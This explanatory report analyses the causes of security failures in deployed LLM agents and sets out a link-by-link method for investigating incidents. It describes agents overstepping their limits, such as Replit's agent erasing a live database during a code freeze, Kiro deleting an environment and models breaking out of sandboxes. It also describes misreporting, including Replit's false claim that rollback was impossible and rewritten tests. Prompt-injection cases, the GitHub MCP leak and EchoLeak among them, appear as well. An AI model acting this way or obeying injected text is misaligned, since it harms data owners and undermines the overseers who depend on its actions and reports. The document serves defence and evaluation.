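# Where security failures in deployed LLM agents originate and how to evaluate them

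## What a deployed agent is and where its security can fail

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) together with the software, tools, credentials and data through which it acts. LLMs are the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A chatbot returns text, but an agent can also run commands on a computer, change files, query a database or send an email. It works in a loop in which the model outputs a step, ordinary software carries it out, and the result becomes input for the model's next step. People use agents to write programs, answer customers, file expenses and look for flaws in computer systems.

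When an agent leaks data, deletes records or attacks a system unrelated to its task, people disagree about why. Some blame the model's choice, while others blame the access someone gave it or the failure to mark the data as sensitive. To judge between these explanations, we need to know the parts of an agent and how a single action passes through them.

### One task, from request to completed action

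Anthropic's post *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into four parts: model, harness, tools and environment. The harness is the software around the model that passes it inputs, runs its tool calls and enforces limits. Tools are the services and applications the model can call on, such as a calendar or a command line. The environment is where the agent runs and what it can reach from there. Security work requires further dividing what the agent can reach into credentials (the keys, tokens, passwords and login sessions that let their holder use a service) and the data those credentials give access to.

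Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, gives an example of the loop. A developer asks the agent to fix the failing tests (short programs that check whether the code works) in a file called auth.ts. The harness sends the model this request, along with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, a request to run the tests. The harness runs them and returns the output, which shows three failures. The model then makes tool calls to read the source file and its test file, and the harness returns their contents. After further calls to make an edit and rerun the tests, all three pass. The loop ends when the model replies with a sentence reporting the fix and no tool call.

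Throughout, the model only produced text. The harness turned some of that text into action, and the developer's permission rules applied at that point. A rule can allow a tool call automatically, hold it for approval or block it. When a call is blocked, the model receives a rejection message and, according to the same documentation, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. An evaluator who sees one blocked call has therefore learned little about whether other routes are also blocked.

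The limits may also cover less than they seem to. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that the sandbox in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which is meant to restrict what a command can touch, applies only to the command-line tool that Codex itself supplies. Tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. Guardrails can also differ considerably between agents that use the same model, because developers change the harness over time. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), for example, treats trimming the harness as part of adapting to better models.

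A coding agent on a laptop, like the one in the bug-fixing example, usually runs its commands under the developer's own login. If the developer then asks it to publish the fix, it needs a second credential, an access token for the code repository. The agent can also reach any data the developer's login can open, not just the two files it read.

For this reason, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) takes the tool call as its basic unit of analysis. A tool call can involve up to four parties: the user who asked for the task, the model that chose the action, the running software that holds the credential, and the service that receives the request. In a conventional application, a logged-in person presses a button and the program checks that person's rights. With an agent, planning steps, retrieved documents and sometimes other agents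 come between the person and the request the service receives.

### Five links between trigger and consequence

Most incidents involve a chain of five links: a trigger, the model's decision, the authority to carry it out, the data or system the agent can reach, and the consequence. If the agent erased a company's customer records during the bug-fixing job, the chain might look like this.

| Link | In this invented case | What could have stopped it there |
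|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The tests fail because a database returns an error nobody planned for | A working test database |
| Decision | The model chooses to erase the database and rebuild it | A model that stops and asks the developer |
| Authority | The developer's login, which the agent uses, can delete databases | A login limited to the code and its tests |
| Data or system within reach | The database holds live customer records and has no label to show it | A separate system for live records, with no connection to the agent |
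| Consequence | The company loses the records | A recent backup |

A change at any row would have prevented the harm to the customers, so each party to a dispute can truthfully point to a link that someone else is responsible for. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, a catalogue of public disclosures, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) likewise call agent failures system failures, because the model's behaviour does harm in combination with credentials, tools, untrusted content and delegated authority. (Their employer sells agent-security products, which they disclose.) They also distinguish realised harm, which a real party suffered, from weaknesses that someone has only demonstrated.

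### What can set an agent off

The trigger that gets the most attention is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material an agent reads and the agent treats it as an instruction. In Anthropic's example, an agent searching a user's inbox finds an email containing an instruction to forward the last ten messages to an outside address. A vulnerable model might comply, although the user never asked for this.

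Agents are vulnerable because the model receives the user's request and a stranger's email as parts of one input. Developers train models to give some parts priority and mark other parts as data, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes such measures as laying a distinction between instructions and data over a technology that inherently lacks it. Tools make this weakness more dangerous because manipulation that once produced incorrect text now produces incorrect actions (*LLM agents security duality*, 2026).

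An ordinary request from a legitimate user can also start the chain if it asks for something the user has no right to. An unexpected system state can do the same. In a harmless example from Anthropic, an agent submits receipts from a business trip, and the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent does not know the cap or what other rules might apply. It might pause and ask whether to look up the policy, which is what Anthropic wants, or it might guess or look for a way around the check.

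A no-attacker failure is harm, or a near miss, in which nobody supplied malicious input. The term applies regardless of who was at fault. The model may have chosen badly, an administrator may have connected the wrong database, or, as often happens, both. For example, Replit's coding agent reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions to change nothing. A filter for hostile text would not have helped, because there was no hostile text to detect.

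### Whose authority the agent is using

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines whether that party may make it. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent can authenticate with a valid token and still lack authority for the specific request.

Least privilege is the rule that an account gets only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. It goes back at least to a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder on protecting information in computers. An agent is over-privileged when it holds more permissions than its task requires, or holds them for longer. For example, an agent that still holds a token issued for one afternoon's migration is over-privileged after the migration ends, even if the token granted only the permissions the migration needed.

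The first thing to establish about an agent is whether it has its own identity or borrows the user's, according to Michael Scott, security chief at Immuta, which sells data-access controls (Help Net Security, *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*). Agents commonly borrow the user's identity, which also gives them access the user never intended for the task. In IT-Online's *What the OpenAI incident teaches us about workload identity* (2026), Nicolas Blank of the consultancy NBConsult described an identity that can read several data sources, call management interfaces and retrieve secrets. Someone may have approved each of these permissions separately without considering what they allow together.

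An agent can go well beyond its task using only legitimate access. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure because the agent could do more than anyone meant it to do. In a containment failure, the agent defeats a control and gains access that nobody gave it. An accurate list of permissions therefore describes the agent's reach in an authority failure but not in a containment failure.

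Agents readily reproduce an old security problem, which *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates with an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so staff gave it permission to write to any file there. The directory also held the company's billing records. A user who did not have permission to write to the billing file named it as the destination for the compiler's optional debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permission rather than the user's, so the compiler overwrote the billing information.

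Hardy found it hard to say who was to blame, because the code that wrote the output had been correct until somebody widened the compiler's permissions. The underlying problem was that the compiler acted with authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and had no way to keep them apart. A confused deputy is a program in this position that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Hardy's remedy was to have the user give the compiler a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it, so that the compiler would never use its own rights by accident.

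*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security (2026)* gives an example in which an employee asks an agent for everyone's salary. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent has access for administrative work and fetches the figures. If R is the set of permitted (party, resource) pairs, the error occurs when (employee, database) is not in R, (agent, database) is in R, and the agent carries out the request. The employee has logged in properly, and the request need not be deceptive.

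Prompt injection fits the same description, with the email's author in the employee's place. The NCSC suggests treating it as exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase marks a difference from Tymshare, where programmers could in principle have rewritten the compiler to keep its two authorities separate. Nobody can yet do that reliably inside a language model. This is a strong reason to check each tool call outside the model, against the rights of the person who made the request.

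Such a check still depends on someone having labeled the data by sensitivity. Data without a sensitivity label is called unclassified here, which is unrelated to the government category of the same name. For example, a rule that stops an agent from emailing confidential files outside the company will not stop it from emailing a spreadsheet of medical claims that nobody marked confidential. Security staff may not be able to supply the label. Scott said that a security chief does not necessarily know whether a dataset suits a given business task, and that the data's owners often do.

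### The dispute over behaviour and access

Specialists in identity security, the field that manages accounts and their permissions, argue that the AI safety debate has focused on the wrong thing. A comment published in German by Global Security Mag in September 2026 argues that alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend, do not show what the model can technically reach. *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* (Sancho, 2026) makes much the same argument, following the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. In Help Net Security's *The AI safety conversation is focused on the wrong layer* (2026), Ev Kontsevoy, chief executive of Teleport, said that "identity determines whether a mistake becomes an incident" and that getting identity right removes most of the real risk.

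Model developers and alignment researchers reply that an agent should behave well even when other safeguards fail, because one eventually will. Anthropic took that position in September 2026, in its assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems. It conceded that none of them would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, but it still counted the models' conduct as a failure in its own right. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had admitted that the company relied largely on a single layer of defence, and had argued that containment and monitoring do not address why a model took a dangerous action.

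Both sides have a commercial interest in their argument. Teleport and Immuta sell access controls, and Sancho works for TrendAI, a security vendor. Anthropic sells models, and customers who trust a model's conduct will give it more work. These interests don't make either argument wrong, and Anthropic's account of its own models' recklessness seems unlikely to attract customers. Access controls also have support from people with less at stake. Surapani and colleagues, who are affiliated with universities and an airline, conclude that agent safety cannot be reduced to model alignment, and *Back to the Future* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, argues for stronger agent identity.

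The access argument is strongest for worst cases. Behavioural tests cannot cover every situation an agent will meet, but an agent with no route to the payroll system cannot leak the payroll, whatever it decides. This guarantee lasts only as long as the control does, and in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox through a previously unknown flaw. Permissions also don't control how an agent uses them. An agent that deletes expired records needs permission to delete records, and only its judgement keeps it from deleting the wrong ones. Kontsevoy offers no figures for the claim about "most of the real risk", and any figures would be hard to produce without knowing how often agents choose badly.

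### Testing answers and testing actions

An evaluator can check a chatbot's answer by reading it and comparing it with the truth. This is not enough for an agent because, as Bolin notes, its output is "not limited to the assistant message". In the bug-fixing job, the main output was a changed file. If the agent had rewritten the tests so that they could not fail, its closing report that all the tests pass would have been the same.

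A test of actions therefore needs a starting state, working tools and realistic permissions, and the evaluator has to inspect what the agent left behind. For example, AgentDojo, a widely used set of prompt injection tests, has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases, and it checks the state of the simulated environment after the agent has finished. An evaluator who checks only the final state can still miss unsafe actions. If an agent opened a file of passwords on its way to a correct fix, the code may show no trace of it, and only the transcript, the stored record of the agent's inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results, will show it. For failures that involve no attacker, Kumar and colleagues suggest varying the workload, the state of the system and the permissions without including any hostile text.

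Wrong answers can also hurt people if someone acts on them. Kumar and colleagues put these cases in a separate category because a human took the harmful step. That person had a chance to notice the error first. When an agent acts, a person gets that chance only if the harness stops and asks for approval before running a tool call.

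## How to find the cause of an agent incident

An investigator has to work out what happened at each of the five links from trigger to consequence. This means first preserving the records, then rebuilding the timeline from them, and finally asking whether changing each link alone would have prevented the harm.

### Preserving the records

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts a method from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from the pilot's error back to the airline's management. It sorts the causes of agent incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors are what the developer built in, such as training data, standing instructions and harness code. Contextual factors are the task, tools and information the agent encountered during use. Cognitive errors are observable faults in what the agent noticed,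 understood, decided or did, and the term applies whether or not the agent has a mind.

To tell the possible causes of an incident apart, investigators can ask for activity logs, system documentation and tool information. The logs should cover every input and output of the model and of the harness around it, including any written reasoning. The documentation should give the exact model version, its settings and recent changes. The tool information should show what each tool could do, how the agent got access to it, and what state it was in before, during and after the incident.

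Their list omits the sensitivity labels on the data and the approvals people gave. An investigator needs both, so the table below includes them.

| Link | Records to preserve | What they help establish |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | User's request, standing instructions, everything the agent read, tool errors | Whether hostile text, a user or an unexpected system state began the chain |
| Decision | Model version and settings, written reasoning, all tool calls including failed ones | What the agent tried to do, and whether it does so again in a replay |
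| Authority | Credentials used, their permissions and expiry dates, approvals, including standing ones | Who allowed the action, and whether anyone meant to |
| Data or system within reach | Labels in force that day, list of connected systems, whether each was live or a test copy | Whether a rule could have recognised the data as sensitive |
| Consequence | Backups, the receiving service's own logs, list of who obtained the data | How much harm followed, and whether anyone can undo it |

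Some of this evidence disappears quickly. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt for no retention. A company that notices a leak after two months may have only what its own harness recorded. Public reports seldom supply the missing information. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that incident reports rarely document approval requirements or the scope of an agent's actions consistently enough to compare incidents.

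Copying the records can also expose secrets. When a developer tells Claude Code to stop asking for permission to run a command, it saves the exact command, including any password, in a settings file. According to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*, the security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of such files, and others in chat transcripts. The investigator should therefore restrict access to the evidence, write down what each exposed credential allowed, and then have the owner replace it. Replacing a credential before writing this down may erase the evidence of what it allowed.

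### Rebuilding the timeline

The investigator next merges the harness's log with the logs of the services the agent called into a single timeline. For each harmful action, the timeline should show what the agent had read by then, which credential it used, who approved the call, and what the service did in response. The timeline usually has to start before the session, because the agent's authority to take the action may come from a token that an administrator issued months earlier.

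The agent's own explanation is a lead to check against the logs. According to Tom's Hardware, Replit's agent told a user that it had "panicked instead of thinking" after it deleted a database. When a model answers a question about its reasons, it generates new text that may not describe what produced the action. Ezell and colleagues give a similar warning about reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Companies' first explanations can also change, as Anthropic's did for its 2026 test incidents.

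### Changing one link at a time

Lawyers call the next step a "but for" test. The investigator names one feasible change at a link, holds everything else constant, and asks whether the harm would still have happened. The change must be specific enough to test, such as "the model asks before it deletes a database" rather than "a better model."

The logs may be enough to determine whether the agent's permissions contributed to the incident. If a narrower credential would not have allowed the logged call, that call would have failed. But agents often try another route when a call is refused, so this check shows only that the logged route would have been blocked.

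To examine the decision link, investigators usually need to replay the incident in a copy of the environment, with the same model version, prompts and tool states. They need several replays because a model can act differently on the same input. Suppose the agent deletes the database in 12 of 50 replays. Deletion was then a regular risk of that set-up. The investigators can change one thing, run another 50 replays and compare the results. Ezell and colleagues think a severe incident could justify giving investigators access to the harness code and even to the model's internals.

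Without such access, investigators may have to report the cause as unknown. Ezell and colleagues illustrate this with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract private data. The repair could depend on whether Copilot mistook the email's text for the user's request or identified it as external and followed it anyway. Public advisories describe the trigger but do not show which of these happened.

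The test can also give a wrong answer when the harm could have happened in two ways. If an agent holds two tokens and either one can delete the database, removing only one doesn't prevent the deletion, so neither looks like a cause. The investigator then has to remove both together.

### Replit: a freeze that existed only in the prompt

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nobody may change the software. By SaaStr's account, the instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters. After database queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands that erased 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin's team had not realised that the development version and the live app shared one database.

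Changing the trigger might have prevented this deletion, but another odd result could have led to the same thing a day later. A different decision by the model would have prevented it, but eleven warnings had already failed, so a twelfth was unlikely to help. SaaStr says that Replit's system could not enforce a freeze, so the freeze was only an instruction that the model might or might not follow. Removing the agent's permission to change live data would have prevented the harm whatever the model decided. Giving the agent a separate test database would have too, since it would have erased only test records.

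At the consequence link, the harm was smaller than it first seemed. The agent said that a rollback (restoring an earlier version) would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data. According to Fortune (2025), he believed the agent had either made up its answer or not known the options. SaaStr adds that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. The agent's false answer about the rollback was a second bad decision, and it nearly made the loss permanent.

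Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and within days announced separate development and production databases. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database, which holds live data, and can read it only through a read-only copy. But if the agent removes a table from the development database, publishing the app also removes it from production. Replit flags changes that could destroy data and waits for the user's approval, so the protection in this case depends on the user reading the warning.

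### Kiro: what "user error" leaves out

In mid-December 2025, Amazon engineers let the company's Kiro coding agent change a system that customers use to examine their cloud costs. According to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, which relied on four people familiar with the matter, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the resulting interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees also told the newspaper that Amazon's AI tools received the same permissions as their operators, and that the engineers had not required the usual second approval.

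Amazon replied publicly that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event was extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual action. It also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

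Amazon's account supports a "yes" at the authority link, because a narrower role would have blocked the deletion. It does not support a "no" at the decision link, because it shows only that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, not that a person would have. To rule out the decision as a cause, Amazon would need to show that the deletion was a reasonable response to the problem, or that engineers given the same problem choose it about as often as Kiro does. Its statement provides neither kind of evidence, which the customers who buy Kiro from Amazon would want.

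The published accounts also disagree about the two-person sign-off. Wang and colleagues write that Kiro "bypassed" it, which suggests that the agent got around a working control. The Financial Times reported that the engineers never applied the control. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for production access, which fits the Financial Times account better, but only the approval records would settle the question.

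Bonner (2026), in *AI Agents in Production*, calls the distinction between user error and agent error "largely academic" when companies give agents engineers' access without equivalent controls. That seems right if the aim is to find one culprit, since the outage needed both the permission and the choice to delete. It is less convincing as a guide to repairs, because peer review protects the systems where Amazon requires it, while a Kiro less likely to delete things would also protect customers who have no peer review.

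### GitHub: one token for every repository

The 2025 GitHub case was a demonstration by researchers and harmed no one. It involved the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a user whose agent could access a public code repository and several private ones. Anyone on GitHub could post an issue, such as a bug report, in the public repository. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, hostile text in one of them led the agent to publish private information, including the user's salary and plans to move abroad.

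Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, gives the root cause as a single token that covered every repository the user could reach. A token limited to the public repository would have prevented the leak. Defra's *Official Technical Assessment*, written for British government teams, recommends GitHub's fine-grained tokens because the older "classic" tokens give access to all repositories.

The token was one of several conditions necessary for the leak, so calling it *the* root cause leaves out the others. In DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, the developer Simon Willison describes a combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. Removing any of these would have prevented the leak, and so would a refusal by the model. A replay with a current model instead of Claude 4 Opus might end differently,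 but the token would still give access to the same repositories.

A person could also have stopped it. Claude Desktop asked users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs says, without giving a figure, that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. An investigator should therefore record whether a person approved the specific call or had approved all such calls in advance.

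GitHub's later changes act at different links in the causal chain. In August, GitHub (2025) began blocking tool calls that would put detected credentials into public repositories. This protects passwords and keys, but it would not have blocked a salary, which is not a credential. In December, GitHub (2025) added an optional lockdown mode, which keeps an agent from seeing public issues and comments by people without permission to change the repository. This would have removed the trigger in the demonstration. DevClass had called an earlier proposal of this kind "crude", because it would also discard many useful contributions from outsiders.

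### NordLayer: the same exposure ten times

TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports a case that the security company NordLayer observed through its own monitoring product. A quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to a configuration file for an access token it needed. The same file held production passwords and credentials for personnel and business-analysis systems. The assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an external AI service in 10 sessions over three weeks. TechRadar doesn't report that anyone misused the passwords, so the only established harm is that the file's contents were exposed.

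There was no attacker, and the assistant was following the project's instructions. Withdrawing its permission to read the file would have prevented the exposure, but it would also have stopped the review, which needed the same file that held the token. The better change, at the data link, was to store the token separately. The assistant could also have extracted only the line it needed.

But removing the other passwords from the file would not have prevented every exposure. In a fresh copy of the project without the file, the assistant retrieved all of the computer's environment variables (settings that programs can read), which held further passwords. The investigator therefore has to remove the passwords from both places to see the effect on exposure.

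Poor storage is enough to explain the first exposure, but explaining the nine that followed also requires asking why nobody had noticed. Vakaris Noreika of NordLayer said that agents do not retain rules between sessions, so a lesson from one session may be lost in the next. In one session, the assistant recognised the leak and advised replacing the credentials. The company could have prevented the other nine exposures if it had detected the first and changed its set-up.

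### When causes multiply

Each incident has several necessary causes, so someone will ask which was the main one. Suppose a company's agent handles 10,000 tasks. Hostile text appears in 1% of them, and the model obeys it 5% of the time. When the model obeys, the credential permits the harmful act in 80% of cases, and the data is sensitive in 50% of the cases where the act is permitted.

Expected harms = 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 2

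Of the 10,000 tasks, 100 contain hostile text. The model obeys it in 5, the act goes through in 4 of those, and 2 of those 4 involve sensitive data. A model that never obeyed hostile text would prevent the harm in both cases, and so would a credential that never permitted the act. By this measure each cause is responsible for 100% of the harm, so the shares can't be treated as parts of one total.

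Comparing partial improvements doesn't show whether the model or its access is the main cause either. Cutting obedience tenfold, from 5% to 0.5%, leaves 0.2 expected harms, and so does cutting permission tenfold, from 80% to 8%. But cutting obedience by four percentage points leaves 0.4 expected harms, while cutting permission by four points leaves 1.9, which makes the model look like the main problem. The access looks worse if we compare the share of attacks each stopped, since the model stopped 95% of the attacks it met and the permissions stopped only 20% of those that reached them. These calculations are all correct, so the question has no single answer until someone specifies which changes they are comparing.

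The figure of 2 is also an average. If the harms occur independently, about one in seven batches of 10,000 tasks will have none by chance, so a single batch without harms after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked.

### When the model and the access are not equal

The tie between the two tenfold cuts assumes that changing one rate leaves the others unchanged, which is often untrue in real systems. Multiplying the rates is still valid, because each rate is a share of the cases left by the previous one. But suppose new training cuts obedience tenfold, and the attacks that still work are all aimed at an administrator's agent that handles personnel files. For that agent, the credential always permits the act and the data is always sensitive, so the expected number of harms is 0.5 instead of 0.2.

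A single fault can also weaken two links, as when a mistake in handling credentials undermines a defence against hostile text. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644* (2026) records such a flaw in GitHub's lockdown mode, which filters text from outsiders. In one configuration, the server kept using the first user's credentials when it checked content for later users, so the filter could misjudge what was safe.

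People may work around a restriction. In another NordLayer case that TechRadar describes, a company's official MCP connection appeared to keep an assistant out of internal documentation. An employee asked whether a newly created access token would work instead, and it did. An estimate based only on the official connection would have overstated the benefit of blocking that connection.

Attackers who can retry make a larger difference. If the model obeys with probability *p* on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that it obeys at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The table applies this formula to the 100 tasks with hostile text and counts at most one harm per task. The calculation holds permission fixed for each task, so repeating a forbidden request never makes it succeed.

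| Attempts per task | Expected harms, no change | Obedience cut tenfold | Permission cut tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 25.7 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 39.8 | 15.8 | 4.0 |

With 100 attempts, the tenfold cut in obedience reduces harm by a factor of only about 2.5, while the cut in permission still reduces it tenfold. This is a good argument for putting access first when attackers can try repeatedly with little effort and without being noticed. The advantage shrinks if repeated attempts tend to fail for the same reason, or if monitoring stops the attacker after a few. The argument doesn't apply to the incidents involving Replit, Kiro or the NordLayer passwords, where nobody was attacking.

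Limiting permissions can't prevent harm done through actions the task requires. Suppose half of the permitted harmful acts in the example are emails sent by an agent whose job is to send email. The company can then reduce the share of harmful acts that permissions allow from 80% to 40%, leaving 1 expected harm, but any further cut would stop the agent from doing its job. Ganesan, who proposes strict limits on agents' credentials, concedes that an attacker could still misuse the services an agent is allowed to use. To prevent the remaining harm, the company would need the model to make better decisions, a check on each email's content and recipients, or a person to approve each email.

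### The cause and the cheapest repair

The link-by-link test finds the changes that would have prevented the last incident. The choice among them also depends on cost, side effects and how many other incidents each change would prevent. Replit's agent made a bad decision, but separating the databases was a quick repair that also protects live data from later bad decisions.

The multiplication example can help with this choice, even though it can't show how much each cause contributed to the incident. Suppose that narrowing the credential costs $3,600, training the model to resist hostile text costs $18,000, and either would cut expected harms from 2 to 0.2. Narrowing the credential would cost $2,000 per harm prevented and the training $10,000, so the company should start with the credential. The training would then prevent only 0.18 further harms, at a cost of $100,000 per harm. It might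 still be worth buying if a single leak would cost millions, or if the credential limit might fail, as GitHub's filter did.

The cheapest place to fix a failure also depends on who pays for the fix. A company that rents a model can quickly restrict an access token's permissions but cannot retrain the model. The model's developer can spread the cost of better training across all its customers, including those who will never restrict their tokens.

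## What incident records and surveys show about causes

An investigation can establish that a narrower credential would have prevented one incident, but showing whether over-privileged agents fail more often than others requires data on many incidents and a count of the agents that had no incidents. As substitutes for that data, researchers have used catalogues of publicly reported incidents and surveys in which companies describe their own.

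### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry from 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures, academic demonstrations and court records. Their search produced 602 candidates, and merging 115 duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record needed a retrievable web page and a verbatim quotation from it that established the event or weakness. The team excluded another 52 leads from the statistics because they did not meet this requirement.

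The rule guarantees that a source made a claim, but the claim may still be wrong. Each record counts once, whether it covers a campaign with thousands of victims or one user's lost data. One curator assigned or settled the labels, and a second person then checked them all while seeing the curator's answers, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed independently. The team's employer sells agent security. A corrections process independent of the company was planned but not yet running when the team froze the data.

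Whether a record involves realised harm depends almost entirely on how the case became public.

| How the case became public | Records | With realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild: someone observed an attack or attempt in real use | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| No-attacker failure | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure: a finder reported a flaw so that the vendor could fix it | 199 | 2 | 1% |
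| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

The pattern is unsurprising because people rarely report a failure that involved no attacker unless it did some damage, and researchers who demonstrate a flaw usually take care not to hurt anyone. In one of the few exceptions, a demonstration ran code on the machines of 16 users who had not consented.

The overall 38% therefore describes the mix of records in the registry. A risk rate would be the share of agents or tasks that led to harm, but the registry doesn't count total agents or tasks. If researchers published another 100 harmless demonstrations, the 38% would fall to 31% (184 of 587) even though agents would be no safer.

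The share of records involving realised harm depends on which sources are included. The full catalogue includes some physical machines that don't use generative AI, so Kumar and colleagues also analysed the 336 records in which a generative system took the action. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realised harm. But a single research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realised harm. Excluding that site raises the share to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

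The same problem can make autonomy look more dangerous than it is. Among the 336 records, the share with realised harm rises from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous agents. However, 76 of the 83 assistant records came from researchers and flaw reports, while 33 of the 59 records about fully autonomous agents came from real attacks and failures. When Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares in the full catalogue as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of disclosure types, most of the pattern disappeared. The adjusted shares were 42% for assistants, 41% for agents that need approval, 34% for semi-autonomous agents and 45% for fully autonomous ones.

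The registry is better evidence about what can happen. Adding up its breakdown of the 336 records shows that 34 of the 81 realised harms (42%) involved no attacker, so an evaluation consisting only of attacks would miss a kind of failure that has repeatedly hurt people. The 42% can't be taken as the share among all harms, because most never become public.

### The missing field

The registry cannot settle the dispute over privileges. Tool access is unknown in all 487 records, and the sources give too little detail about the agents' authority for Kumar and colleagues to analyse it, so over-privileged agents cannot be compared with others. The sources for 390 records also don't show whether any control held or failed.

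The team also tagged the records with codes from a list of ten risks to agents published by OWASP, a non-profit that writes security guidance. One code covers an agent that misuses a legitimate tool within its granted privileges, and another covers abuse of identity or privilege. Counts of these two codes are a poor measure of whether behaviour or access causes more trouble, because one record can carry both, and automatic rules alone assigned the codes for 175 of the 451 records that have any. More importantly, the first code applies whether or not the agent's privileges were wider than its task required. Replit's agent had permission to change the live database whose records it deleted, and that permission was part of the problem.

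The gap may also hide the benefits of access control. When a token's narrow permissions block a deletion, there is usually no incident to report, and Kumar and colleagues note that successful controls seldom appear in public records. A catalogue of failures can therefore contain many cases where permissions were too broad and almost none where narrow permissions worked. Such a catalogue is also likely to miss good decisions by models, such as when an agent stops to ask before deleting a database.

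### Two other collections of failures

Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University selected 695 incidents from two public repositories holding 3,754 records. They included only cases in which a deployed agent caused an actual failure or harm to someone using or encountering it, which excludes demonstrations where nothing went wrong for a real person. They found candidates by searching for the names of 98 agent products, an "agentic" tag, and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. They also checked 280 records that the search had not returned and found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, though all 23 fit the existing categories.

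Wang and colleagues sorted the incidents into 12 failure modes, and one incident could have several. All 12 appeared both at low autonomy, where the user takes part in every step, and at high autonomy, where the agent acts on its own between contacts with the user. The form of the failure changed with autonomy. The agent was highly autonomous in 54 of the 60 cases where a failure was visible but nobody had time to stop it.

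The coding was more careful than in most such work. Two researchers independently labelled 139 incidents, and their agreement on the failure modes ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the collection covers much more than agents with credentials. About 65% of the incidents are at low autonomy, including ones involving companion chatbots and an image editor that lightened a student's skin. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the high-autonomy incidents may have required no new categories partly because the categories came mostly from low-autonomy cases.

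The incident counts do not establish that agents' behaviour causes far more failures than their permissions do. "Boundary violation", in which an agent went beyond what the user understood they had delegated, appears in 261 incidents. "Overextension of delegated authority", in which an old permission carries over into new activities, appears in 44. However, Wang and colleagues use "boundary violation" both for agents doing more than the user asked and for users being unable to tell what an agent could access. The label therefore combines the agent's decision with its authority, the two links that the dispute is about.

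Their examples show the same overlap. A coding agent deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS in about nine seconds, which illustrates the failures that nobody had time to stop. But the agent used a token that someone had issued for managing web domains and that also allowed it to delete production data.

Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent's failures depend more on how a company sets it up than on the model's competence. Their cases make this plausible, but the collection contains no controlled comparison of one model doing the same task under two set-ups. They propose that evaluators run that comparison.

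In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) examined 62 failures and divided the control of agents into four layers: the individual agent, groups of interacting agents, human supervision, and operations such as monitoring and rollback. Their main result is that 51 of the 62 failures (82%) had contributing problems in more than one layer. This fits the view that most incidents have several necessary causes, but the 82% figure is much less reliable than it looks.

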